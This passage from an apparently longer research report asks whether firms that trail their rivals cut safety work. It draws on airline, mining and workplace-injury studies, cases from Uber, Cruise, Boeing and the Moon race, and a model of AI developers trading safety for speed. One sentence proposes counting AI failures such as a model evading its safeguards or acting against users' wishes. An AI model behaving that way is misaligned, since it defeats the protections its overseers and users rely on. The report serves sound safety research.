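| The industry's leaders | 7 | −0.001 |

In the last row, the estimated effect of distance from the leaders is about zero, but it rests on only seven results. Its margin of error runs from about −0.11 to 0.10, which is wide enough to include the figures in the other two rows. These results are therefore too imprecise to show whether firms react to the frontier itself.

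### Is cutting safety work more like a bribe or an investment?

If skipping a safety test is like paying a bribe, the Chinese results suggest that developers will do it more as they fall further behind. If it is like expanding a shipyard, it is likely only among developers that could survive a bad outcome, not those close to failure.

Skipping a safety test is like paying a bribe in that it helps the firm at once. It costs nothing, so a developer that is short of money can do it as easily as a rich one. It is also easy to hide, since users can't tell from a finished model which tests the developer left out. And it often breaks a norm, most clearly when the developer has published a policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for. Strong competition and weak legal institutions, which strengthened the link between poor performance and bribery in China, would also make skipping tests more attractive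 to an AI developer, because it would lose ground to rivals if it delayed and wouldn't be punished for leaving tests out.

But almost everyone recognises bribery as a crime, and managers who would never pay a bribe may see nothing wrong with a shorter safety test. They may honestly believe that the test was excessive or that the model is too weak to be dangerous. This difference weakens the comparison, but it doesn't make corner-cutting less likely. If shame and fear of prosecution hold some struggling companies back from bribery, fewer would hold back from an omission that is legal and defensible. Cancelled tests are also harder to hide than bribes. A bribe needs only two people and a false receipt, whereas a company's safety staff know when it has cancelled their tests, and any of them can resign and talk.

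Some decisions to take less care resemble investments because they are large, public bets. A developer that releases a powerful model early and without its usual safeguards could gain many customers or suffer a scandal, so its managers would probably weigh the decision as they would a new factory. If so, the shipbuilding study suggests that when a developer performs worse than it did in the past, it will take the same risks or greater ones if it has a rich parent. The study also suggests that a fragile developer will take fewer risks, unless its managers fear a late launch more than a scandal.

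Safety work also resembles research, because both cost money now and pay off later, if at all. When the Chinese companies fell short, their research spending did not change consistently. This suggests a third possible prediction: if managers treat safety spending like research spending, falling behind should have no consistent effect on it.

The bribery comparison seems to fit ordinary corner-cutting best, in which managers shorten a test, lower a threshold or start an evaluation too late to affect the launch. These steps take little time or money, and outsiders rarely see them. The investment comparison fits public decisions better, such as releasing a model's parameters or dropping a published commitment. A developer under pressure could therefore look steady in public while its internal testing got worse, and a ranking based on published policies would not reflect that.

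Even if the bribery comparison is right, it gives no reason to expect a large effect. The correlation in China was −0.03, and the link disappeared where legal institutions were strong. If the link were as weak among AI developers, how far behind a developer is would be a very poor predictor of how carefully it tests its models.

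## Do struggling companies in dangerous industries have more accidents?

Airlines allow a more direct test than bribes and shipyards, which are only stand-ins for safety. US carriers must disclose their finances and federal investigators record their accidents, so researchers can check whether accidents become more common after a bad financial year.

### Accidents after a bad year

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose measured financial health by operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the airline. She counted an event as an accident if someone died or was seriously injured, or if an aircraft was substantially damaged. The average airline had 1.35 accidents a year, few of them fatal.

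Such small counts vary a lot by chance, so Rose used a Poisson model, a standard tool for rare events. It gives every flight a small chance of an accident, which depends on the airline's circumstances:

expected accidents = departures × e^(*a* + *b* × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors included the year, the average length of flights, the airline's experience and its share of international flights. Rose used the previous year's margin because accidents are expensive and could lower profits in the year they happen. If *b* is negative, airlines have fewer accidents after more profitable years.

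Rose estimated *b* at −0.97. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with about 7 percent fewer accidents the next year, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate is just short of statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average. Lasting differences in management quality therefore can't easily explain the link. The result supports the within-firm version of the claim, though it concerns profit rather than technical rank.

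The link was strongest at smaller airlines. The table shows what Rose's within-airline estimates imply when the margin falls by 10 percentage points.

| Airline's departures per year | Number of airlines | Change in accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | +32% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | +20% |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | +7% (not reliably different from zero) |

The accident data are too sparse to rule out that all three groups react alike. Rose found a clearer difference in reports of "incidents", hazardous events that stop short of an accident. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents, while large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. She suggests that the largest airlines may be watched more closely by the regulator or may be able to raise money more easily in a bad year.

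Unlike the small Japanese shipbuilders, these small airlines seem to have become riskier after bad years, perhaps because skimping on maintenance is cheaper and easier to hide than building a factory. But Rose had no good data on safety spending, so she could not show that the airlines had cut spending on maintenance or training.

A small airline with a higher accident rate is more dangerous to fly with, but it can still have fewer accidents than a large airline because it has fewer flights. At 3 accidents per million departures, an airline with 225,000 departures a year would average 0.68 accidents a year. An airline with 75,000 departures and a rate 32 percent higher would average 0.30, less than half as many.

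### Why earlier studies found nothing

An earlier study by the economist Devra Golbe, in 1986, found no significant relationship between airlines' profits and their safety. Golbe's data covered 1952 to 1972, according to *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024). Rose argues that the earlier studies had too few accidents to detect a modest effect. When she split her own data into ten-year periods, *b* stayed negative but its margin of error doubled, and the result was no longer conclusive.

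Later studies mostly support Rose's findings. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) used a longer run of US data and found worse safety at less profitable airlines, especially small regional ones. Researchers also found the link in Canada and in a sample of 110 airlines from 26 countries.

Pérez-Granja and colleagues analyzed quarterly US data from 1991 to 2018 using a model that allows for the many periods in which an airline has no accidents. They found that more profitable airlines were less likely to have any accident, but among airlines that did have accidents, the more profitable ones had more of them. The accidents of profitable airlines were less severe. A single estimate of profit's effect on safety may therefore combine two opposing effects.

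Economic theory doesn't settle the question either. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, explains that shareholders of a nearly bankrupt airline can lose no more than their stake, so they may want managers to skimp on maintenance and risk an accident. But many failing airlines look for a buyer, and a crash would lower the sale price, which gives their managers a reason to be careful.

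### Danger close to the target

Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern in a 2013 study of 133 US airlines. The airlines had 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. Drawing on Cyert and March's theory, Madsen compared each airline's profitability with a goal based on its recent past. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its goal, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10 percent that profitability deviated from the goal in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

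A company is most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving would let it meet its target. Suppose an airline wants a profit of $100 million and expects $98 million. It could reach its target by putting off $3 million of maintenance and training. The same saving would be too small if it expected $60 million, and unnecessary if it expected $140 million.

Madsen doubts that managers make this trade consciously. He points to earlier research showing that people unknowingly take risks to reach goals, and recommends reminding staff about safety when a target is within reach. Below the target, risk falls as the shortfall grows, which is the opposite of what prospect theory would suggest. Managers far below the target may be thinking about survival rather than the target, or may have become too rigid to try anything new.

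Madsen describes accidents as peaking at the target, and Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker read the study the same way in *Flying safe*. Pérez-Granja and colleagues instead summarise it as finding more accidents below the target and fewer above it.

A peak could explain why earlier studies disagreed. A straight line through the data will show accidents falling as profits rise if most airlines in the sample are above their targets, and rising if most are below. Rose and Madsen also measured different things. An airline that earns a 1 percent margin every year is weak by Rose's measure but on target by Madsen's, so both would expect it to be relatively dangerous.

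When an airline's profits suddenly collapse, Rose's results imply that it will have more accidents the next year, while Madsen's imply fewer. Rose's finding has more support from other airline studies. But Madsen's data are more recent, and research on other industries has found a similar danger when companies are near their financial targets.

If Madsen's pattern holds for AI, the developers most tempted to skip safety tests would be those near the frontier that could catch up by releasing a few weeks early. A developer a year behind would still be behind even if it skipped every test.

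### After an accident

The organisation researchers Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve studied what airlines do after a crash. They combined data on aircraft ownership with worldwide records of "hull losses", accidents that leave an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. An airline can respond by selling aircraft of a suspect model and buying ones it considers more reliable. This is expensive, because it sells at a discount and buys at a premium.

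Gaba and Greve found in *Safe or Profitable?* (2019) that less profitable airlines sold aircraft more readily after a hull loss than more profitable ones did. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* gives the figures. Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent after a hull loss, compared with 29 percent at those with high profits. Among airlines with poor safety records, the less profitable ones were 50 percent more likely to sell. They also responded more to bad press about their aircraft.

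Gaba and Greve think managers of unprofitable airlines focus on survival and put safety ahead of profit, because another crash could put the company out of business. Weak airlines may also sell aircraft partly because they need cash, but this explanation is less convincing because replacements are expensive.

This can be true even if Rose is right that weak airlines have more accidents, because a struggling airline can choose its aircraft carefully and still be careless about maintenance. Senior managers decide which aircraft to own, and they know that the press and the public will notice. Many people below them decide how long to spend on an inspection or how much training a crew gets, often under a budget that someone else has cut. Gaba and Greve suggest that senior managers may even replace aircraft to make up for cost-cutting elsewhere that they suspect is dangerous.

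A struggling AI developer could show the same split if its executives withdrew a model after a public scandal but its engineers still had too little time to test the next one.

Selling an aircraft also improves the airline's own safety more than the public's, because the aircraft will carry another operator's passengers unless the buyer scraps it.

Studies of railways show that companies also have goals for safety itself. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. The goal, or "aspiration level", in their study was an accident rate. When a railway's accident rate was close to that level, it learned mostly from its own operations and accidents. When the rate was well above or below that level, the railway learned less from its own experience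 and more from the experience of other railways.

So a railway with an unusually bad safety record looked to other companies for answers rather than simply freezing, which is possible only if companies can find out about each other's accidents. In *My Accident or Yours*, Dahlin and Baum list four ways to learn from failure: a company can study its own accidents, copy what others did after theirs, follow an outside investigator's recommendations or obey new rules based on patterns across the industry. Three of the four need information from outside the company. A lagging AI developer can't learn much from the leaders' failures if the leaders keep them private.

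### Injuries at work

Researchers can measure the effect of financial pressure more precisely for workplace injuries than for airline accidents, because airline accidents are rare while millions of Americans are hurt at work each year. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used government injury records from 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 listed companies between 2002 and 2009. They expected safety spending to be easy to cut because its benefits are slow to appear and hard to measure.

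Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), injuries at the same workplace were 5.6 percent higher the following year. Current injuries were unrelated to future debt, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this evidence was weaker because the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

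They then looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. In each case they compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Effect on cash | Estimated change in injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those of companies with foreign profits | More | −8.7% |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those of companies with a lot of debt falling due | Less | +11.9% |
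| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | More when prices rose | −8.4% |

The last column shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow. Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash each event gave or took away, so the sizes are rough. The credit crisis is the weakest test, because the two groups of workplaces differed before it and their injury rates were following different trends. The oil test covered only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. But a flaw in one test would not explain why all three found effects in the same direction.

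An earlier study found that companies with more debt broke fewer workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that a company can save money in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety worsened after companies broke the terms of their loans and their lenders gained more power to demand cost cuts.

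Other companies are under pressure despite having plenty of money. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared companies that met stock analysts' profit forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share with companies that missed them or beat them by more. The study covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports a median of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at companies that met or just beat the forecast, and 3.69 at the others. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12 percent.

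Companies that just reached their forecast had more injuries when their employees produced more, which suggests faster work or longer hours, and when they cut optional spending, which includes training and supervision. The link between just reaching a forecast and injuries was weaker where unions were strong, injury insurance was expensive or the company relied on government contracts. Each of these makes injuries more costly for managers or harder for them to ignore.

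The pattern resembles Madsen's peak, except that Caskey and Ozel counted companies that narrowly missed their forecast in the safer group, even though they were also close to it. Being close to a target may therefore not be enough to make a company less safe. Many of the companies that narrowly met their forecast probably did so by pushing workers harder and cutting costs.

Harm to outsiders is a closer parallel to an AI accident than harm to employees, who at least know that their workplace is dangerous and can complain or leave. *Meet, Beat, and Pollute* (2022) found that US companies released 15 percent more toxic material when they were close to their profit forecasts than when they were far above or below them.

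### Booms can be dangerous too

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether companies are safest in a boom, as they would be if accidents came only from a shortage of money. It studied US metal mines, using changes in world metal prices that no single mine could control. A high price gives a mine more money for safety, but it also makes every hour of lost production more expensive.

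Injuries and safety violations at mines increased substantially when the price of their output rose. But mines had fewer injuries when they received extra cash that gave them no added reason to produce. More money therefore does improve safety, but the temptation to produce more while prices are high can outweigh that improvement.

AI developers face a similar trade-off. Suppose a new model would earn the leader $100 million a week and a laggard $5 million. Two more weeks of safety testing would cost the leader $200 million in delayed sales and the laggard $10 million. The leader can afford the delay more easily, but it has more to gain by skipping the extra testing. The mining evidence suggests that an AI boom could make leaders less careful even as it makes them richer.

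### Low profit is different from low technical rank

These studies are about companies that were short of money or straining to reach a financial target. None of them measured whether a company was technically behind, which is a separate problem. A struggling airline could buy the same aircraft as a profitable one, and a mine with old equipment could be highly profitable when metal prices were high.

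These findings are therefore most relevant to an AI developer whose weak models have left it short of money. An independent start-up that loses customers because its model is worse could end up like the small airlines Rose studied, while Meta, with its advertising profits, would not. A leading developer with heavy debts would face some of the same pressure as a struggling airline.

Being short of money may also tempt a company differently from being technically behind. A company that is short of money may dismiss safety staff or cancel training to cut costs, while one that is technically behind wants to save time and may be willing to spend more on safety staff if that gets the safety work done sooner. For a company that is technically behind, the evidence on injuries and faster work is therefore more relevant than the evidence on debt.

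### Regulators and accident counts

The companies in these studies also operated under safety regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets minimum standards for airlines, which limits how much a struggling airline can save on safety. Khadivar and colleagues found that airlines from 70 countries had better safety records where laws were stricter and governments enforced them well, after allowing for the airlines' finances. Because of this regulation, Madsen regards aviation as a conservative test and expects the same pattern in less regulated industries. If he is right, financial pressure could affect safety more at AI developers than at airlines.

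Airlines also face other pressure to operate safely. Rose notes that insurers can raise premiums for careless airlines, passengers can avoid them, and pilots and flight attendants have a strong reason to object to unsafe practices because they are on board. AI staff may object to a rushed release too, but they are no more exposed than anyone else to most of its dangers.

The accident count would be the hardest part of Rose's study to reproduce for AI. Her data included the number of flights and nearly 1,000 accidents that met a fixed definition, but her main estimate was still only borderline significant. With a handful of leading AI developers and a few years of records, an effect of the same size would be almost impossible to detect. A single catastrophe would be very little evidence about whether leading or trailing developers are generally more careful.

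Researchers can count smaller failures instead, such as a model evading its safeguards or taking actions that users did not want. These are more like airline incidents than accidents, because someone has to notice them, decide that they matter and report them. Rose warned that safety-conscious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents than careless ones. Likewise, an AI developer may have a long public list of failures because it looked harder for them than others did.

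## In past technology races, was it the laggard that had the accident?

The airline and mining studies measured companies' finances, not their technical rank. Rank can be studied directly in individual accidents, and investigators' reports often record which precaution a company dropped and why. A company's rank has to be judged from evidence that predates the accident, because companies usually fall behind soon after hurting someone, whatever their rank was before.

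### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was clearly behind. It had set up its self-driving unit in 2015, six years after Google began the project that became Waymo. In autumn 2017 Waymo started testing cars near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, while Uber's cars still needed a person ready to brake.

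The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had programmed the car not to brake in an emergency if braking could no longer prevent the collision. It had also switched off the automatic braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had built in. After the crash, engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars so that Volvo's braking system could run at the same time as Uber's driving system.

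That left the operator, who was looking at her phone. Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made logging easier. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. Uber's unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing.

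Uber dropped the second operator to get more cars on the road, as the claim about laggards predicts, but a leader would also want more test miles. The NTSB did not mention rivals in its statement of probable cause. It blamed the distracted operator first, then Uber's "inadequate safety culture", and listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further factors. It is reasonable to guess that trying to catch up contributed to the crash, but the investigators did not draw that conclusion.

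### Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco

Cruise led Waymo on fleet size and fares in San Francisco before its accident, so it doesn't fit well as an example of a company rushing to catch up. In August 2023 Cruise was running up to 300 robotaxis at a time in the city, while Waymo was running about 100 of the 250 it had available, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise, Waymo Face Pivotal Vote in San Francisco*. Cruise had been charging for some of its rides for 14 months, while Insurance Journal's *Two Rival Robotaxi Services OK'd to Operate Throughout San Francisco* (2023) described Waymo's rides there as free. Waymo did have more experience, having run driverless taxis in the Phoenix area since 2020.

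On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped. The car's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car then tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that studied the collision, concluded that a human driver in the Cruise car's place would probably not have avoided hitting her either. But an alert human would have realised something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

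Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on how the company then dealt with regulators. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators the next day. In most of those meetings, staff tried to play the full video over a faulty internet connection and never mentioned the dragging aloud. They also kept showing reporters a clip that ended before the dragging. Fortune (2024) recounts that by the end of the month, California had withdrawn Cruise's permit and regulators were accusing the company of withholding important details.

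Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators. The finding on deception deserves some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. It also did not review the safety of Cruise's cars and operations, so it could not establish whether competition with Waymo contributed to the collision.

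Other people blamed speed. Cruise's new president, Craig Glidden, said in The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024) that Cruise had been "really moving fast and other competitors were not". *Slashdot Summary*, which condenses The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023), reports that insiders blamed a culture that put speed before safety. In their account, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated its smaller competitor Lyft, which is a different motive from wanting to catch up. Parker, Guerrero and Melendez (2025), in *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale*, likewise contrast a cautious Waymo with a hurried Cruise. All of these accounts came after the collision, when Cruise's speed looked like the obvious cause.

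Waymo later became the clear leader. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent, and 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, a reduction of 95 percent. These figures imply that its cars were in about 185 injury crashes, roughly 3 of them serious, including crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo publishes the numbers itself, and Quartz (2026) points out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

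Cruise had driven a little over five million miles when it had its accident. Over that distance, a fleet would have about a 5 percent chance of a serious crash at Waymo's later rate, and would average about one at the human rate. Cruise's record looks worse than Waymo's and about as good as a human driver's, but a single accident is very weak evidence for either comparison, and Waymo's figures come from newer cars and more cities.

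As with large and small airlines, the safer fleet can still have more crashes if it drives more miles. A fleet that drove five million miles and crashed at the same rate per mile as human drivers would have had about 19 injury crashes, a tenth of Waymo's total.

### Boeing's answer to Airbus

An official inquiry did link an accident to catching up with a rival in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that were expected to cut fuel use by up to 15 percent. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737 and preferred an entirely new aircraft. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August Boeing had dropped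 the new design and announced the MAX, a 737 with new engines. One industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

The larger engines made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down, and allowed the software to act on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

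In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), congressional staff wrote that Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo, and that this led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule. They gave examples:

- In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the work of retesting the aircraft's electronics after changes.
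- In 2013 managers rejected a computed airspeed reading that pilots could have checked against the measured one. It would have cost money and might have obliged airlines to train pilots in simulators, which Boeing had promised to avoid.
- In the same year, employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have meant more certification work and more training.
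- In 2016 Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing that Boeing had just made the system more powerful.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report alone, but they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records, many of them Boeing's. Some of the report's examples are stronger evidence than others. Nobody has shown that another 2,000 hours of testing would have exposed the fault in MCAS, but the effort to avoid extra training directly affected what pilots knew about the system.

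This case supports the claim only if Boeing was behind. Boeing was one of two companies that dominated the market for large airliners, and the 737 was a long-established success. But Airbus had offered the more efficient engines eight months earlier, and a major customer was about to leave Boeing. If people can call Boeing a laggard or a market leader depending on whether they want to defend or attack the claim, the case can't test whether trailing firms take less care than leading ones.

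The Boeing case is more useful as a test of whether one firm becomes less careful when it falls behind. The timing in 2011 fits that idea, since Boeing changed its plans within months of the threat from Airbus. The rest of Boeing's history fits less well. Its 787 was ahead of its Airbus rival, yet regulators grounded it in 2013 after battery fires, and the NTSB found flawed safety assumptions and poor FAA oversight there too. Former employees also told the committee that finance had been displacing engineering at Boeing since a merger in 1997, long before the 2011 threat.

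Boeing does not seem to have become more careful again after it caught up, either. By March 2017 it had more than 3,600 orders for the MAX. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, warned that production pressure was damaging quality and said he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. Boeing kept increasing production. By then the pressure came from having so many orders to fill, similar to the pressure in the metal mines when prices rose. Boeing was not short of money, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019.

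### Two accidents in the Moon race

In 1967 both sides in the race to the Moon lost crews within three months of each other. The United States was ahead in crewed spaceflight by then. It had launched sixteen crewed missions to the Soviet Union's eight, and its astronauts had made the first docking in orbit in 1966. The Soviet Union had not flown anyone since March 1965.

NASA, the leader in the race, had the first accident. On 27 January 1967, three astronauts died when fire broke out in the Apollo 1 capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, which made ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the crew could not open the inward-opening hatch in time. NASA had not classified the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel. Its earlier spacecraft had used pure oxygen without a fire, which may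 have made the danger harder to see. NASA's review board listed the combustible materials, vulnerable wiring and poor means of escape, and did not attribute the fire to competition with the Soviet Union.

On 24 April 1967, Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. All three uncrewed launch attempts of the new spacecraft had gone seriously wrong. One craft was lost after its controls failed, an accident on the launch pad wrecked the second, and the third came back with a hole in its heat shield. Soviet managers went ahead with a crewed flight anyway. Later accounts from inside the programme describe political pressure for a success after two years without a Soviet crewed flight. This roughly fits the claim that laggards take greater risks, but the Soviet government kept its inquiry secret at the time, so there was no public finding to compare with NASA's.

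Both programmes were under pressure to reach the Moon first. NASA also had President Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline, which would have applied even if the Soviet Union had dropped out. The two accidents show that a close race can be dangerous for both sides, but they are not clear evidence that it was more dangerous for the side that was behind.

### Laggards that waited

Eighteen months later the roles reversed, and the United States, the leader, took a risk that the Soviet Union avoided. The Soviet Union had a spacecraft, Zond, that could have carried cosmonauts around the Moon before any American got there. But in November 1968 an uncrewed Zond lost cabin pressure and crashed on its return, and Soviet managers kept cosmonauts off it. In December NASA sent three astronauts around the Moon on Apollo 8, partly out of fear that the Soviet Union would get there first. No crew had flown on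 its Saturn V rocket before, and engines had failed on the rocket's previous test. The mission succeeded, and the Soviet Union lost its chance to send the first people around the Moon.

Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving unit in 2021, is a more recent example of a company that waited. In October 2024, although it was earning almost nothing, it postponed the launch of its driverless trucks from the end of that year to April 2025 to finish its safety checks. Aurora is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because although it was years behind Waymo's taxis, Waymo had stopped developing trucks, and Aurora was near the front among truck developers.

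Uber and Cruise also slowed down after their accidents, when they were further behind than ever. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, then restarted on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour, with Volvo's automatic braking switched on. Cruise's executives said in 2024 that they were in no rush to return, although The Star observed that going slowly risked leaving them far behind Waymo. Regulators had suspended both companies' permission to operate, so some of this caution was compulsory. It still fits the idea that managers who fear for the firm's survival avoid risk. Another injury could have ended either programme, whereas before the accidents their managers could worry mainly about being slow.

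### What a handful of accidents can show

| Accident | Rank beforehand | Did the inquiry blame catching up? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1, 1967 | Ahead in crewed flight | No |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Behind in crewed flight | Findings kept secret |
| Uber, 2018 | Behind | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Strong in the market, late with new engines | Yes |
| Cruise, 2023 | Ahead in fleet size, behind in experience | Outside its scope |

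Two of the five accidents clearly happened to the side that was behind, and one to the side that was ahead. The other two, Boeing's and Cruise's, could be classified either way, so laggards had between two and four of the five.

Even if laggards had four out of five accidents, that would not show that they are more dangerous, because a race usually has one leader and several laggards. Suppose there are 20 races, each with one leader and four laggards, and every company has the same 10 percent chance of a serious accident. On average, 2 of the 20 leaders and 8 of the 80 laggards would have one, so laggards would have 80 percent of the accidents.

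Calculating an accident rate also requires counting the companies that had no accident, and case histories rarely cover them. By 2018 dozens of companies had permission to test self-driving cars in California. Most of them trailed Waymo and never killed anyone, and no federal agency has written a report on why. Risky decisions that turn out well are also left out. If Apollo 8 had ended in disaster, the table would include it as a famous example of a leader cutting corners.

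Hindsight adds a further bias, since investigators look for pressure only after something has gone wrong. The managers of the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule. The clock looks damning after two crashes, but programmes whose aircraft flew safely may have had similar ones.

These accidents may also share a cause unrelated to rank, which is poor supervision. The NTSB criticised Arizona's oversight of Uber, and the House committee found that the FAA had delegated too much of its checking to Boeing employees. In China, too, falling short was associated with suspected bribery only where legal institutions were weak. Poor supervision may matter more than a company's place in the race, or being behind may be dangerous mainly where supervision is poor. Five cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

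A fairer test would start with a list made before anyone knew the outcome, such as every company with a Californian testing permit on a given date. Researchers would rank the companies from most to least advanced, using only what people knew at the time, and then compare their crashes per mile. As in the early airline studies, there might still be too few crashes to detect a difference.

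## What do models of an AI race predict for the developer that is behind?

Researchers can't use real accidents to separate the effect of a company's rank from the effects of its size, money or regulators. They can isolate rank in a mathematical model because they choose how the companies differ. But they also choose what counts as winning and who suffers in a disaster, and those choices largely determine whether the laggard, the leader or both take less care in the model. Most of the models also assume that companies correctly work out what is best for them, which leaves out panic, habit and misplaced hope.

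### How a close rival lowers the leader's safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's safety affects the chance of disaster, because the other teams never finish.

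Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster, and a team that wins without one gets 1. A team that loses to a team whose AI works gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it minds losing as much as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the expected payoffs as *s* for the winner and (1 − *e*)*s* for a loser, where *s* is the probability that the winner avoids a disaster.

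Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also what it can then expect to gain. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing, which is the gap divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

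With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but losing already gives it an expected payoff of 0.2 (half of 0.4). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would expect from losing. If the follower narrows the gap to 0.05, it still loses, but the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 percent.

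The follower's safety level is 0.2, lower than the leader's 0.4. The leader goes no higher than 0.4 because the follower would then win. In the closer race, the leader's level is 0.1 and the follower's is 0.05. The follower therefore takes less care than the leader, as people suspect, but all of the danger comes from the leader. The follower also becomes less careful as it catches up, contrary to the claim that a developer's care recovers when it closes the gap.

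The formula gives the highest level of safety the leader can keep while staying ahead. If the follower dropped every precaution, the leader would have to lower its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead. The follower would gain nothing by becoming more careful again, so both developers could remain at those levels.

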